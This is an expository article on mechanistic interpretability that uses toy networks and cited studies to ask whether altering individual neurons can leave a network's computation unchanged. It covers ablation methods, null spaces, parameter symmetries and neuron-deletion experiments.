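# Can individual neurons change while a neural network's computation stays the same?

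## What does it mean to change a neuron but keep the computation?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function built from many small units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by a set of weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function to produce a single number, its activation. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer's activations feed the next. The weights come from training, in which an algorithm adjusts them a little at a time until the network performs its task well. Nobody chooses what any particular neuron will do. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work that out afterwards, and to explain a network's behaviour by what happens inside it.

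Suppose we alter two neurons in a trained network and run it again on the same input. If its behaviour changes, the two neurons presumably had some part in producing it. If its behaviour stays the same, that alone doesn't show that they had no part, or that neurons were the wrong thing to explain. *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion* (Morcos and Barrett, 2018) has an interactive diagram of a small network in which readers can click to delete a neuron and see how the output neurons respond. Deleting a neuron from an artificial network takes a line or two of code. Deleting neurons to study their role also has a long history in neuroscience. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (Barrett, Morcos and Macke, 2018) describes it as a way to find out how relevant single neurons are to the overall computation, and adds that technical constraints make it hard to carry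 out on one cell in a brain.

"Alter" can mean at least half a dozen different operations, and "behaviour doesn't change" can mean several different results. It helps to have a network small enough to work through by hand.

### A network with three neurons

Suppose a network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two possible answers, "cat" and "dog". Its three neurons use the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative numbers into zero:

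- h₁ = ReLU(x₁)
- h₂ = ReLU(x₂)
- h₃ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

The score for "cat" is h₁ + h₂, the score for "dog" is h₃, and the higher score wins. For input A, (3, 1), the activations are 3, 1 and 2, so "cat" wins 4 to 2. For input B, (2, −2), they are 2, 0 and 4, so "dog" wins 4 to 2.

Together, the three neurons form a population, and their activations form a vector, which is (3, 1, 2) for input A. Each score is a readout, meaning a weighted sum of activations that a later part of the network uses. The weights are (1, 1, 0) for "cat" and (0, 0, 1) for "dog". A fixed weighted combination of neurons, treated as one variable, is called a direction because it corresponds to a line in the three-dimensional space where each neuron is an axis. For example, h₁ + h₂ measures how far the activations reach along the line halfway between the first two axes. Of the two directions, only "dog" coincides with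 a single neuron.

If we lower h₁ by 1 and raise h₂ by 1, the "cat" score is still 4. Both neurons have changed, but every later part of the network receives the same input as before. The set of all changes with this property is the null space of the readouts. If we instead set both neurons to zero, "dog" wins by 2 to 0. So even for two specific neurons and one input, whether the computation stays the same depends on how the neurons are changed.

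### Where the neurons are in a language model

Most large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector of numbers for each token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. It starts as a representation of the token itself, and each layer adds its result to it. Attention layers move information between positions. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, which contain the neurons, process each position separately.

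An MLP layer multiplies the residual stream by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers and applies a nonlinearity to that list, one entry at a time. A second matrix, the down-projection, then shrinks the list back to the width of the stream. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, defines a neuron as one coordinate of the list just before that last step. The output of the layer is therefore

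m = h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + h₃w₃ + …

where each w is a fixed vector of weights belonging to one neuron. A neuron affects the rest of the model only by adding its own vector to the stream, scaled by its activation, and later layers receive nothing but the sum. Each coordinate of m is a readout in the same sense as the "cat" score. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write the whole bookkeeping in one line: the stream after a layer equals the stream before it, plus the attention output, plus m. After the last layer the model converts the stream into logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary, and from those it computes a probability for each possible next token.

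The residual stream is also a list of numbers, but its coordinates don't count as neurons because its axes have no special meaning. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the stream, along with all the matrices that read from or write to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. The architecture does single out the axes of an MLP layer, because the layer's nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately. Researchers call such a set of axes a privileged basis.

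Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized open model, has 32 layers. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) count 86,016 neurons in six of them (*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*), which works out to 14,336 per layer and nearly 460,000 in all. Each neuron has a separate activation at every token position, so an experimenter who alters a neuron must also decide where in the text to alter it. Shilov and colleagues and Yavuz all intervene only at the final token of the prompt, from which the model predicts the next token.

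### What an experimenter can do to a neuron

The crudest way to change a neuron is to add random noise to its activation and measure how much the output changes. This tests how sensitive the network is to disturbance at that point, and the result depends on the amount of noise. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) studied noise added to a model's input embeddings rather than to single neurons. They suspect that such noise can break a network's internal mechanisms by pushing activations into ranges that ordinary text doesn't produce. If so, the output may change more because the disturbance is unusual than because of what the disturbed component does.

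Zero ablation sets the activation to 0. Doing this to neuron 1 on input A drops the "cat" score from 4 to 1, so "dog" wins. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that there is no particular reason to think of 0 as a neuron's neutral state. Neuron 1 outputs 3 on input A and 2 on input B, and 0 is far from both. Mean ablation inserts the neuron's average over some set of inputs. The average over A and B is 2.5, which leaves "cat" ahead by 3.5 to 2. Resampling inserts the neuron's activation from another input. Using the 2 from input B, "cat" still wins by 3 to 2. So on input A, neuron 1 looks decisive under zero ablation but fairly minor under mean ablation or resampling.

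These results are compatible. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that mean ablation and resampling delete the information that varies across a set of inputs and keep what is constant. If a neuron outputs 5 on every input, resampling it changes nothing, but zeroing it removes a 5 that later layers may depend on heavily. Zero ablation therefore tests whether the network needs the neuron's whole contribution, including the constant part, while resampling tests whether it needs the particular value that goes with this input. Resampling is usually the more relevant test for finding where a network stores the fact that Paris is the capital of France, because a constant output can't distinguish France from Spain.

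Patching also copies an activation from another input, but here the experimenter picks the input to test a hypothesis. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", to which the model should answer "Rome". Patching in activations from the same sentence in Italian will find the components that track the language. Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" will find the components that track the landmark, and leave unchanged everything that would be the same for any landmark.

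Patching can also run in two directions. Copying activations from a different prompt into the original run tests whether the original values were necessary for the right answer. Copying the original activations into the run on the different prompt tests whether they were sufficient to bring that answer back. Heimersheim and Nanda describe two imaginary circuits in which components A and B feed a component C. If C needs both (an AND gate), corrupting either one breaks the behaviour, and restoring only one doesn't bring it back. If C needs only one of them (an OR gate), corrupting just one has no effect. An experimenter who altered single neurons in an OR circuit might therefore wrongly conclude that neither mattered, but altering both together would show that they do. This is one good reason for the thought experiment to use two neurons.

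Swapping exchanges the activations of two neurons and leaves their weights in place. It tests whether the readouts depend on the two neurons differently. In the toy network, swapping neurons 1 and 2 doesn't change the output, because the "cat" score weights them equally. But swapping neurons 1 and 3 on input A turns a clear "cat" into a tie.

All of these alterations last for a single run. Editing weights changes the network itself, so it affects every input. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* compares it to highly targeted brain surgery. Changing the weight of neuron 1 in the "cat" score from 1 to 0 has the same effect on the output as zeroing neuron 1 on every input. Editing the neuron's incoming weights changes which inputs activate it and by how much, so it tests how the network behaves with a different neuron in that place rather than without one.

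Whichever method an experimenter chooses, the later layers normally compute with the altered activations, so the effect on the output includes any resulting changes in what those layers compute.

### Measuring whether the output survived

The loosest standard is that the network still gives the same top answer. This is easy to understand but can mislead, because "cat" beats "dog" whether the scores are 4 to 2 or 2.1 to 2. A change can remove most of the lead without changing the answer, and a tiny further loss can then change it. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that such all-or-nothing measures can hide components that matter, or make one of many contributors look like the only one because it happened to push the score past the threshold.

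A finer measure is the margin, which is the score for the network's answer minus the score for a named alternative. On input A, the margin of "cat" over "dog" is 4 − 2 = 2. Zeroing neuron 2 lowers the "cat" score to 3, so the margin falls to 1, a loss of half. Yavuz reports effects as a fraction of the original margin. On this scale, a loss of 1 means a tie, and a loss above 1 means the alternative wins. Zeroing neuron 1 gives a loss of 1.5, so "dog" wins.

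The margin compares the scores of only two answers. If the toy network has a third answer, "horse", with a score of 3, an alteration that lowers both "cat" and "dog" by 2 leaves the margin between them at 2, but the network now answers "horse". A margin can also grow because the alteration lowered the alternative's score rather than raised the answer's, so Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the separate scores as well.

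KL divergence compares the whole output. It measures how far one probability distribution lies from another, and it is zero only when the two are identical. If p is the original distribution and q the one after the alteration, it is the sum of p × ln(p/q) over all possible answers. Going back to two answers, the scores 4 and 2 become probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12 (the network raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total). With neuron 2 at zero the scores 3 and 2 give 0.73 and 0.27. The divergence is

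0.88 × ln(0.88/0.73) + 0.12 × ln(0.12/0.27) ≈ 0.07.

Zeroing neuron 1 instead gives a divergence of about 0.83. Whether 0.07 counts as "preserved" is a matter of convention. Shilov and colleagues call a group of neurons necessary if zeroing it produces a divergence of at least 0.7, and sufficient if keeping it while zeroing nearly all the other neurons in the same layers produces a divergence of at most 0.2. Because KL divergence compares the whole output distribution, it also registers changes unrelated to the behaviour under study.

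Both measures apply only to the inputs tested. Zeroing neuron 2 has no effect on input B, where its activation is already 0. An experimenter who tried only inputs like B would wrongly conclude that the neuron does nothing, because zeroing it does have an effect on input A. Preserving behaviour on every possible input is a far stronger condition than preserving it on a thousand prompts, and a large model has too many possible inputs for anyone to test them all.

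### The same output by another route

Two networks can produce identical outputs through different computations, just as a pupil who has memorised that 7 × 8 is 56 gets the same answer as one who adds up seven eights. To tell whether a network still performs the same computation, we have to look at its intermediate variables, the quantities it calculates on the way to the answer. In the toy network, a natural candidate is h₁ + h₂, the evidence for "cat".

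| Alteration on input A | Activations | Evidence for "cat" (h₁ + h₂) | Score for "dog" | Margin | Probability of "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 1, 2) | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0.88 |
| Lower h₁ by 1, raise h₂ by 1 | (2, 2, 2) | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0.88 |
| Lower h₁ by 1, lower h₃ by 1 | (2, 1, 1) | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0.88 |
| Raise h₃ by 3 | (3, 1, 5) | 4 | 5 | −1 | 0.27 |

Lowering h₁ and h₃ together changes the evidence for "cat" but not the output probabilities, which depend only on the difference between the scores. Raising h₃ flips the answer without changing the evidence for "cat". Either the output or the intermediate variable can stay the same while the other changes, so an experiment that records only the output can't distinguish the second row of the table from the third.

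The choice of which intermediate variables to check depends on a hypothesis about how the network does its job, and more than one hypothesis may be plausible. Someone who thought the toy network's relevant intermediate variable was the difference between the two scores would say that the third row preserves the computation after all. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest that experimenters sometimes measure an internal quantity directly, such as the activation of a key neuron, but the experimenters still have to decide which quantity to measure.

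Suppose someone zeroes two neurons in a language model and the output barely changes. The neurons may already have been near zero on those prompts, or they may have pushed the output in opposite directions and cancelled out. Other neurons may have supplied the same information, or later layers may have compensated for the loss. The test prompts may also not have required whatever the two neurons do. Only some of these possibilities would support the view that explanations should refer to populations of neurons rather than single neurons. If behaviour stays the same after a neuron is changed, what can we conclude about the role that neuron had?

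## Which changes to neurons leave the output exactly the same?

Some changes to neurons leave the output exactly the same because their effects cancel. For example, if two neurons have activations a = 3 and b = 1, and a readout computes y = 2a + b, then y = 7. Raising a by 1 adds 2 to y, and lowering b by 2 subtracts 2, so making both changes leaves y at 7. Doubling both changes or reversing their signs also leaves y at 7.

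Suppose a later part of the network also uses a second readout, z = a + 3b. The same change to the neurons moves z from 6 to 1. No change to these two neurons can keep both readouts constant, because keeping y constant requires lowering b by twice the increase in a, while keeping z constant requires lowering b by a third of the increase in a.

### The null space of a layer

In general, k independent readouts of N neurons leave a null space of dimension N − k, because each readout adds a condition on the changes that removes one dimension. Readouts are independent if none is a weighted sum of the others.

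Adding a third neuron, c, to the layer gives y = 2a + b + 3c and z = a + 3b + 4c. With three neurons and two readouts, the null space here has one dimension. It consists of raising a and b by some amount and lowering c by the same amount. For a step of 1, y changes by 2 + 1 − 3 = 0 and z by 1 + 3 − 4 = 0. Every change that leaves both readouts the same therefore involves all three neurons. Changing only two neurons would work only if their outgoing weight vectors, each multiplied by the change in its neuron, added up to zero, which requires one vector to be a multiple of the other. The vectors here are (2, 1) for a, (1, 3) for b and (3, 4) for c, and no two are multiples of each other. (A neuron whose outgoing weights are all zero is an exception, because changing it never affects the readouts.) With a single readout, each weight vector is just one number, and any two nonzero numbers are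 multiples of each other, so two neurons were enough in the first example.

The same count applies to Llama-3.1-8B. Each of its MLP layers has 14,336 neurons, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical report, gives the width of the residual stream as 4,096. The down-projection therefore computes at most 4,096 independent readouts. At every token position, the neurons can change together along at least 14,336 − 4,096 = 10,240 dimensions, over 70% of the space, without changing the residual stream at all. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) point out in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that such a change therefore leaves the model's predictions the same.

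Changing only two neurons will almost never leave this layer's output exactly the same. The two changes can cancel only if the neurons' output weights, two lists of 4,096 trained numbers, are exact multiples of each other. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016, where 1 or −1 would mean parallel. Trained weights aren't random, so some of the layer's roughly 103 million pairs are probably much closer to parallel, but they would have to be exactly parallel for the changes to cancel. The dimension count guarantees that a group of neurons can change without affecting the output only if the group has at least 4,097 neurons. So if someone alters two neurons in this layer and the model's answer stays the same, the residual stream almost certainly still changed, and the explanation is either how small the change was or what the rest of the model did with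 it.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) defines a broader set called the behavioural null space. It contains every change to a layer's activations that leaves the model's final output the same for a given set of inputs. For example, adding 5 to every logit at the last step of a language model changes none of the output probabilities. This set is much harder to calculate than a layer's null space because it depends on every later nonlinearity and on the chosen inputs.

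Grant and colleagues also warn that whether such a change is harmless depends on the claim it is supposed to support. Lowering a from 3 to 1 and raising b from 1 to 5 keeps y = 2a + b at 7, but a's contribution falls from 6 to 2 and b's rises from 1 to 5. The change is therefore harmless if the claim is only that y is 7, but not if the claim is that y is 7 mainly because of neuron a, which is no longer true.

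### Can ordinary inputs produce these changes?

The null space describes what would happen if the activations took certain values, but the network's inputs may not produce those values. If a and b are ReLU neurons, raising a from 3 to 4 and lowering b from 1 to −1 is impossible in normal operation, because a ReLU neuron never outputs a negative number. This restricts the pairs for which 2a + b = 7 to the line segment from (0, 7) to (3.5, 0).

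The size of the layer's input imposes a more severe limit. In Llama-3.1-8B, the layer calculates its 14,336 activations from a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, so the activation vectors it can produce lie on a curved surface with at most 4,096 dimensions. The null space has about 10,240 dimensions, which brings the total to 14,336. Two flat spaces whose dimensions add up to that of the space around them usually meet at a single point, as a line and a plane do in three dimensions. A small change of input will therefore typically not change the activations only within the null space. Two quite different inputs might still produce activations that differ only in this way, because the surface is curved, but the dimension count can't tell us how often this happens.

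Activity in the null space can still vary a great deal from one input to the next, as long as visible activity varies along with it. Experimenters can change one without the other, which may put the network into a state that no input would produce. Grant and colleagues give an example in which the natural activations of two neurons fill a disc of radius r. If the first neuron's value is copied from the rightmost point and the second neuron's value from the topmost point, the combination lies about 1.41r from the centre, outside the disc. They prove that patching one coordinate at a time will eventually leave the natural set unless the set is a box with sides parallel to the neuron axes.

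Makelov and colleagues found one way this can mislead. Suppose three neurons feed one readout with weights 0, 2 and 1. On one input their activations are (0, 0, 0) and the readout is 0. On another they are (2, 0, 2) and the readout is 2. Neuron 1 differs between the inputs but has no effect on the readout. Neuron 2 could affect the readout but is 0 on both inputs, so neuron 3 causes the whole difference in the readout. Now suppose an experimenter patches from the second input into the first, but only along the direction that combines neurons 1 and 2 equally. The difference between the inputs along that direction comes entirely from neuron 1, but the patch spreads it over both neurons and produces (1, 1, 0). The readout becomes 2, the same as if the experimenter had copied all three activations, even though neuron 3 is still at 0.

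Makelov and colleagues' real example comes from a language model that has to complete a sentence with the right one of two names. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) recounts that patching a single learned direction in an MLP layer reduced the difference between the two names' logits by 46.7%, whereas patching the whole layer shifted it by only 8%. The same paper notes that the size of the patch doesn't reveal the problem, because a patch along one direction is never longer than the natural difference between the two inputs. In the toy example it is half as long. Makelov and colleagues consider the possibility that the layer really contains two large effects that normally cancel, but they think it unlikely that nearly every MLP layer between two communicating components would be built that way. The misleading patch changed a combination of neurons and not a single neuron, so I conclude only that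 patching directions instead of single neurons does not by itself avoid the null space.

### Changing the weights without changing the function

Changing a network's weights usually changes what it computes, but some changes leave the output exactly the same for every input. These changes are called parameter symmetries, and *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys them.

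The simplest change is permutation. If two neurons in the same layer are exchanged together with all their incoming and outgoing weights, the next layer adds the same terms in a different order, so the output stays the same. For example, if y = 2a + b, with a = 3 and b = 1, then y = 7. Exchanging the whole neurons gives y = 1 + 2 × 3 = 7, but exchanging only their activations and leaving the weights in place gives y = 2 × 1 + 3 = 5. A layer of n neurons has n! orderings that all compute the same function, which is 6 for three neurons and a number with more than 53,000 digits for one layer of Llama-3.1-8B. These orderings differ only in each neuron's position, not in what activates it or what it affects, so an explanation in terms of neurons still holds once its labels are updated.

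Rescaling works for any ReLU neuron, because multiplying the input of a ReLU by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. If we multiply the incoming weights of neuron a by 10, its activation goes from 3 to 30. If we also divide its outgoing weight by 10, from 2 to 0.2, it still contributes 6. We therefore can't tell much from the size of an activation without knowing the outgoing weights. Adding noise of a fixed size to this neuron's activation would also change its contribution ten times less in the rescaled network, although the two networks compute the same function.

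Llama's neurons can be rescaled in a similar way to ReLU neurons. Each one multiplies a plain weighted sum of its inputs by another weighted sum that has passed through a nonlinearity. Multiplying the weights of the plain sum by any nonzero number and dividing the neuron's outgoing weights by the same number leaves the function unchanged. The number can be negative, so whether such a neuron "turns on" by going up or down is partly a matter of convention.

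Splitting replaces one neuron with two copies that have the same incoming weights and whose outgoing weights add up to the original. Neuron a with weight 2 can become two copies with weight 1 each, or with weights 5 and −3. The function is the same in every case, but the results of ablation are not:

| Edit to the weights | Activation | Outgoing weight | Effect on y of zeroing the neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
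| None | 3 | 2 | −6 |
| Exchange a and b with their weights | 3 | 2 | −6 |
| Rescale a by 10 | 30 | 0.2 | −6 |
| Split a evenly | 3 and 3 | 1 and 1 | −3 for either copy |
| Split a unevenly | 3 and 3 | 5 and −3 | −15 for one copy, +9 for the other |

So the effect of deleting one neuron depends on how the network divides its computation among neurons, not just on the function it computes. *Abstraction in Neural Networks* (Lynch, 2024) uses even splitting to protect against failures in a model of brain networks whose neurons either fire or don't. Lynch replaces each neuron of a reliable network with m copies, connects every copy to every copy of the next neuron, and gives each connection the original weight divided by m. If one copy in ten fails, each copy of the next neuron receives 90% of its usual input. Lynch also lowers the firing thresholds somewhat, because otherwise a neuron whose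 input was only just above its threshold would stop firing after the first loss.

Adding neurons also leaves the output unchanged if their outgoing weights are zero or their contributions cancel out. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) show that in networks with one hidden layer, a broad class of symmetries affects the activations only by adding, duplicating and scaling neurons. They then use XOR, where the answer is "yes" when exactly one of two inputs is on, to study how much two networks with the same function can differ inside. Training from random starting points produced six distinct networks with two ReLU neurons each. These networks form two families, whose functions agree on the four XOR inputs but differ on some others.

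To compare networks, Theiss and colleagues measured how similar the population's responses were for each pair of inputs, a standard method in neuroscience. They took one solution, added two identical neurons with zero outgoing weight, and scaled them up. The output was the same on every input, but the useless neurons now dominated the similarity measure and made the network look like a member of the other family. The experimenters built this wider network by hand, so the result shows what can happen. Under certain conditions, choosing the version with the smallest weights makes the pattern of similarities unique again and counts each feature according to its contribution to the function. Many training methods penalise large weights, so trained networks may well be less arbitrary inside than the hand-built ones.

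### Rotating the residual stream

Rotating the residual stream, along with every matrix connected to it, also leaves the output exactly the same, and no neuron's activation changes. Suppose the residual stream at some position is (3, 4), and a neuron reads it with weights (1, 0), which gives 3. A quarter turn changes the stream to (−4, 3) and the neuron's weights to (0, 1), which again gives 3. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, prove that the whole model's output stays the same under such a rotation. *ARO* (2026) stresses that the rotation must be the same in the embeddings, all the layers and the final output matrix, because they share one stream.

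The proof depends on how the model normalises the stream between layers. RMSNorm divides the vector by a measure of its length, which rotation doesn't change. LayerNorm, an older method, first subtracts the average of the coordinates from each one. As *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains, this singles out the direction in which all coordinates are equal, so an arbitrary rotation no longer preserves the output. Ashkboos and colleagues solve this by moving the subtraction into the neighbouring weight matrices, which turns the model into an equivalent one with RMSNorm.

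They rotated the stream so that most of the variation fell on a few coordinates, then deleted the coordinates with the least. Only the deletion changes the output, and Llama-2 70B kept 99% of its performance on a set of standard tasks after up to 25% of its parameters were removed. Rotation can also disguise a copied model. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) proves that a rotated model gives the same outputs as the original even though its weights look different, and offers a test of common ancestry that still works after the rotation.

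### Why nobody can rotate the neurons

The same trick fails inside an MLP layer. For example, if two ReLU neurons have inputs 1 and −1, the ReLU outputs (1, 0). Rotating the inputs by 45 degrees first gives (1.41, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged because neither number is negative. Rotating back then gives (1, −1) instead of the original (1, 0).

If the layer had no nonlinearity, any reversible linear mixing of its neurons, such as a rotation, could be undone afterward without changing the output. Zhao and colleagues state the general condition that a transformation applied before the nonlinearity must have the same effect as some linear transformation applied after it. For ReLU neurons, reordering and positive rescaling meet this condition, but a general rotation doesn't. Their survey also describes networks in which the nonlinearity rescales the whole activation vector according to its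 length. Those networks allow rotation, so their individual neurons have no special status. The neurons in an ordinary MLP layer form a privileged basis because the layer doesn't allow rotation.

This gives researchers a reason to look at neurons, although it doesn't guarantee that each neuron has a role that people can understand. Arora and colleagues compared two ways of describing what the MLP layers of Llama-3.1-8B do when the model matches verbs to their subjects. One used the neurons' activations, and the other used the coordinates of the layers' outputs after the down-projection, which have no privileged basis. The sets of neurons that accounted for the behaviour were about 100 times smaller than the sets of output coordinates. Arora and colleagues suggest that the neurons' privileged basis explains the difference. The result is consistent with that, but the down-projection compresses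 14,336 numbers into 4,096, which could also contribute.

Whittington and Dorrell (2026), in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, give a theoretical argument from neuroscience for why neurons might correspond to meaningful variables. They consider two neurons that have to represent two independent variables, where firing rates can't be negative and firing uses energy. Giving each neuron one variable uses the least energy, because mixing the variables requires more total activity. The result also depends on the inputs and fails for some patterns of association between the variables. It doesn't carry over directly to Llama, whose neurons can output negative numbers.

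### Are these the only symmetries?

In 1992 the mathematician Héctor Sussmann studied networks with one hidden layer and the tanh function, an S-shaped nonlinearity that is symmetric around zero. Because of this symmetry, reversing the sign of all of a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights leaves the network's output the same. *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks* (Farrugia-Roberts, 2023) restates Sussmann's theorem that two of these networks with no redundant neurons compute the same function if and only if exchanging neurons and reversing signs turns one into the other. A network with three hidden neurons therefore has 48 equivalent versions, from 6 orderings of the neurons and 8 combinations of signs.

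A network has redundant neurons in this sense if at least one of four conditions holds:

- a neuron's outgoing weight is zero;
- a neuron's incoming weight is zero, so that its output is constant;
- two neurons have identical incoming weights and biases;
- two neurons have incoming weights and biases that are exact opposites.

In each case a smaller network could compute the same function, and the spare neuron allows continuous changes such as splitting. Weights chosen at random would almost never meet any of these conditions exactly. But Farrugia-Roberts points out that trained weights aren't random, and that training may favour networks with redundant neurons because they compute simpler functions.

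Mathematicians later extended the theorem to several layers and to other nonlinearities. *Affine Symmetries and Neural Network Identifiability* (Vlačić and Bölcskei, 2020) shows how the symmetries of a nonlinearity generate a set of equivalent networks, and under what condition that set is complete. ReLU networks can also have hidden symmetries, which reordering and rescaling don't account for. For example, a ReLU neuron that never receives a positive input always outputs zero, so many changes to its incoming weights have no effect. Zhao and colleagues report that when every layer is wider than the input, a nonzero share of the possible weight settings has no hidden symmetries. In experiments, hidden symmetries became rarer as layers got wider and more common as networks got deeper. For neural networks in general, *Discovering Symmetries in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2026) still lists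 the existence and number of symmetries as open questions.

Sussmann proved that, for the networks he studied, the exact function determines every neuron up to its position and sign, provided that none is redundant. This may be surprising, since a great many arrangements of neurons can do the same job. In these networks, neurons can differ in other ways only when some are redundant or when the function need not be exactly the same on every input. Both conditions generally hold for large trained networks, so the theorem doesn't settle what their neurons must be like. Two separately trained networks also almost never compute exactly the same function.

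Permutation still matters when merging two trained networks by averaging their weights. Suppose both compute y = 2 ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂), but list the two neurons in opposite orders. Averaging the weights position by position gives two identical neurons that each compute ReLU((x₁ + x₂)/2) and have an outgoing weight of 1.5. For the input (3, −3), both original networks output 6, but the averaged network outputs 0. If we first reorder the second network's neurons to match the first's, the averaged network computes the same function as the originals.

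Real networks won't match perfectly after their neurons are reordered, but these symmetries are still useful for averaging models. Zhao and colleagues cite Entezari and colleagues (2022) and Ainsworth and colleagues (2023) for this application. They also cite experiments by Lim and colleagues (2024), who found that after removing permutation and scaling symmetries, one could more often move in a straight line between the weights of two trained networks without a large loss of performance. The midpoint of that line is the average of the two networks' weights. Averaging two transformers would also require a rotation that aligns their residual streams.

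### When the output stays almost the same

Keeping the output exactly the same is a demanding standard, and most experiments test only whether it stays close enough. Whether it does depends more on how contributions are distributed across neurons than on symmetry. Suppose 1,000 neurons each contribute 0.01 to the score for "cat", for a total of 10. Setting two of them to zero lowers the score to 9.98, or by 0.2%. If one neuron instead contributes 5 and the other 999 share the remaining 5, setting that one neuron to zero lowers the score by 50%.

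Deleting neurons at random is a poor way to tell these two networks apart. The second has 499,500 possible pairs of neurons, and only 999 of them include the important neuron. An experimenter who deleted one random pair would have a 99.8% chance of missing it, and would then see a fall of about 0.1%, less than in the network with equal contributions.

Whether the answer changes also depends on the margin between the two scores, because the alteration has to shift that margin by more than its original size. If "cat" scores 10 and "dog" scores 4, "cat" still wins by 5 to 4 after losing half its score. If "dog" scores 9.99, losing two of the thousand equal neurons that support "cat" makes "dog" the winner.

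Having many neurons doesn't guarantee small effects either, because their contributions can have opposite signs. If 505 neurons each add 1 to the "cat" score and 495 each subtract 1, the total is again 10. Removing two positive neurons lowers the score by 20%, but removing one positive and one negative neuron leaves it at 10. Each neuron in that pair has a large effect on its own, since removing it alone would change the score by 10%. Their weights don't have to be parallel, because their contributions only have to cancel for this one score on this one input.

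These calculations cover only what neurons add directly to a score. In a deep network, later layers can enlarge or reduce the shift before it reaches the output, so an experimenter can't determine from one layer's weights how much damage the whole network will tolerate.

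## How much damage do trained networks tolerate, and why?

Experimenters test how much damage a network tolerates by removing neurons and running the network without them. The best-known of these experiments used image classifiers and started an argument about whether the neurons that are easiest to understand also matter most.

### Deleting neurons in random order

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, damaged three kinds of image classifier: a small network with two hidden layers that recognises handwritten digits, an 11-layer network for small photographs in ten categories (the CIFAR-10 dataset), and a 50-layer network for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in a thousand categories. The two larger networks are convolutional, which means that they apply the same weights at every position in an image. The neurons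 that share a set of weights form a feature map, and the researchers removed a whole feature map at a time. A single "unit" in a convolutional network can therefore stand for hundreds of neurons that detect the same pattern at different positions.

The researchers removed units one at a time in random order by setting each to zero, and measured the accuracy after each removal until no units were left. In the larger networks they did this only in the last three layers. Plotting accuracy against the number of units removed gives a cumulative ablation curve, which starts at the intact network's accuracy and ends at chance. They repeated this with ten random orders so that the result wouldn't depend on a single order.

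To compare networks that generalise with networks that memorise, they shuffled some or all of the labels in the training data. No pattern connects a shuffled label to its image, so a network can only learn it by memorising the pair. All the networks reached nearly 100% accuracy on their own training images, and the experimenters used those images to measure the damage. Networks trained on shuffled labels lost accuracy much faster than networks trained on true labels, although more shuffling did not always lead to faster loss. The same happened when the experimenters added random noise to all the units at once, so the difference isn't limited to deleting single units.

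Morcos and colleagues suggest that a memorising network has more to store and so uses more of its capacity, which makes a random deletion more likely to remove something important. If they are right, tolerance of random damage partly measures how much of the network is unused.

They also trained 200 networks with the same structure on the same correctly labelled photographs, varying only the starting weights, the order of the data and the learning rate. The five that did best on new photographs tolerated more damage than the five that did worst. In another set of 192 networks with more varied training settings, the area under the ablation curve had a rank correlation of 0.914 with accuracy on new photographs. This correlation is strong enough that one could make a fair guess at how well such a network generalises from how much damage it tolerates. They say that more complicated datasets still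 need testing.

Replacing a unit's activation with its average did more damage in these networks than setting it to zero, contrary to the usual advice on ablation. Morcos and colleagues don't explain this, but a ReLU unit may be off for most images and strongly active for a few. Zero would then be a normal state for the unit, and the average would be a value it hardly ever takes.

### Are the easily understood neurons more important?

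A neuron that responds only to cats is much easier to describe than one that responds to some burgers, some planes and a giraffe. Morcos and colleagues measured how specific a neuron's responses are with a class selectivity index. They took the neuron's average activation for the category that activated it most, subtracted its average for all other categories, and divided the difference by the sum of the two averages. A neuron that averages 9 for cats and 1 for everything else scores (9 − 1)/(9 + 1) = 0.8. A neuron that responds equally to everything scores 0, and one that responds only to cats scores 1.

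A unit's selectivity predicted very little about the damage from deleting it. The rank correlation between the two was 0.095 in the digit network. In the CIFAR-10 networks it was −0.428, so deleting a selective unit tended to do less damage, though nearly all of this correlation came from the early layers. Selective units were no more important than others in the ImageNet network either. Morcos and Barrett summarized the result informally by saying that "cat neurons" were no more important than confusing ones. The paper also suggested that highly selective units might harm performance and that studying them might mislead researchers.

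Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall accuracy is the wrong measure. One of their networks sorted photographs into 365 kinds of place, and one of its units responded to beds. Deleting that unit lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. A loss of 23 points in one category out of 365 lowers the average by only 0.06 points, so an experimenter who recorded only the average would miss it.

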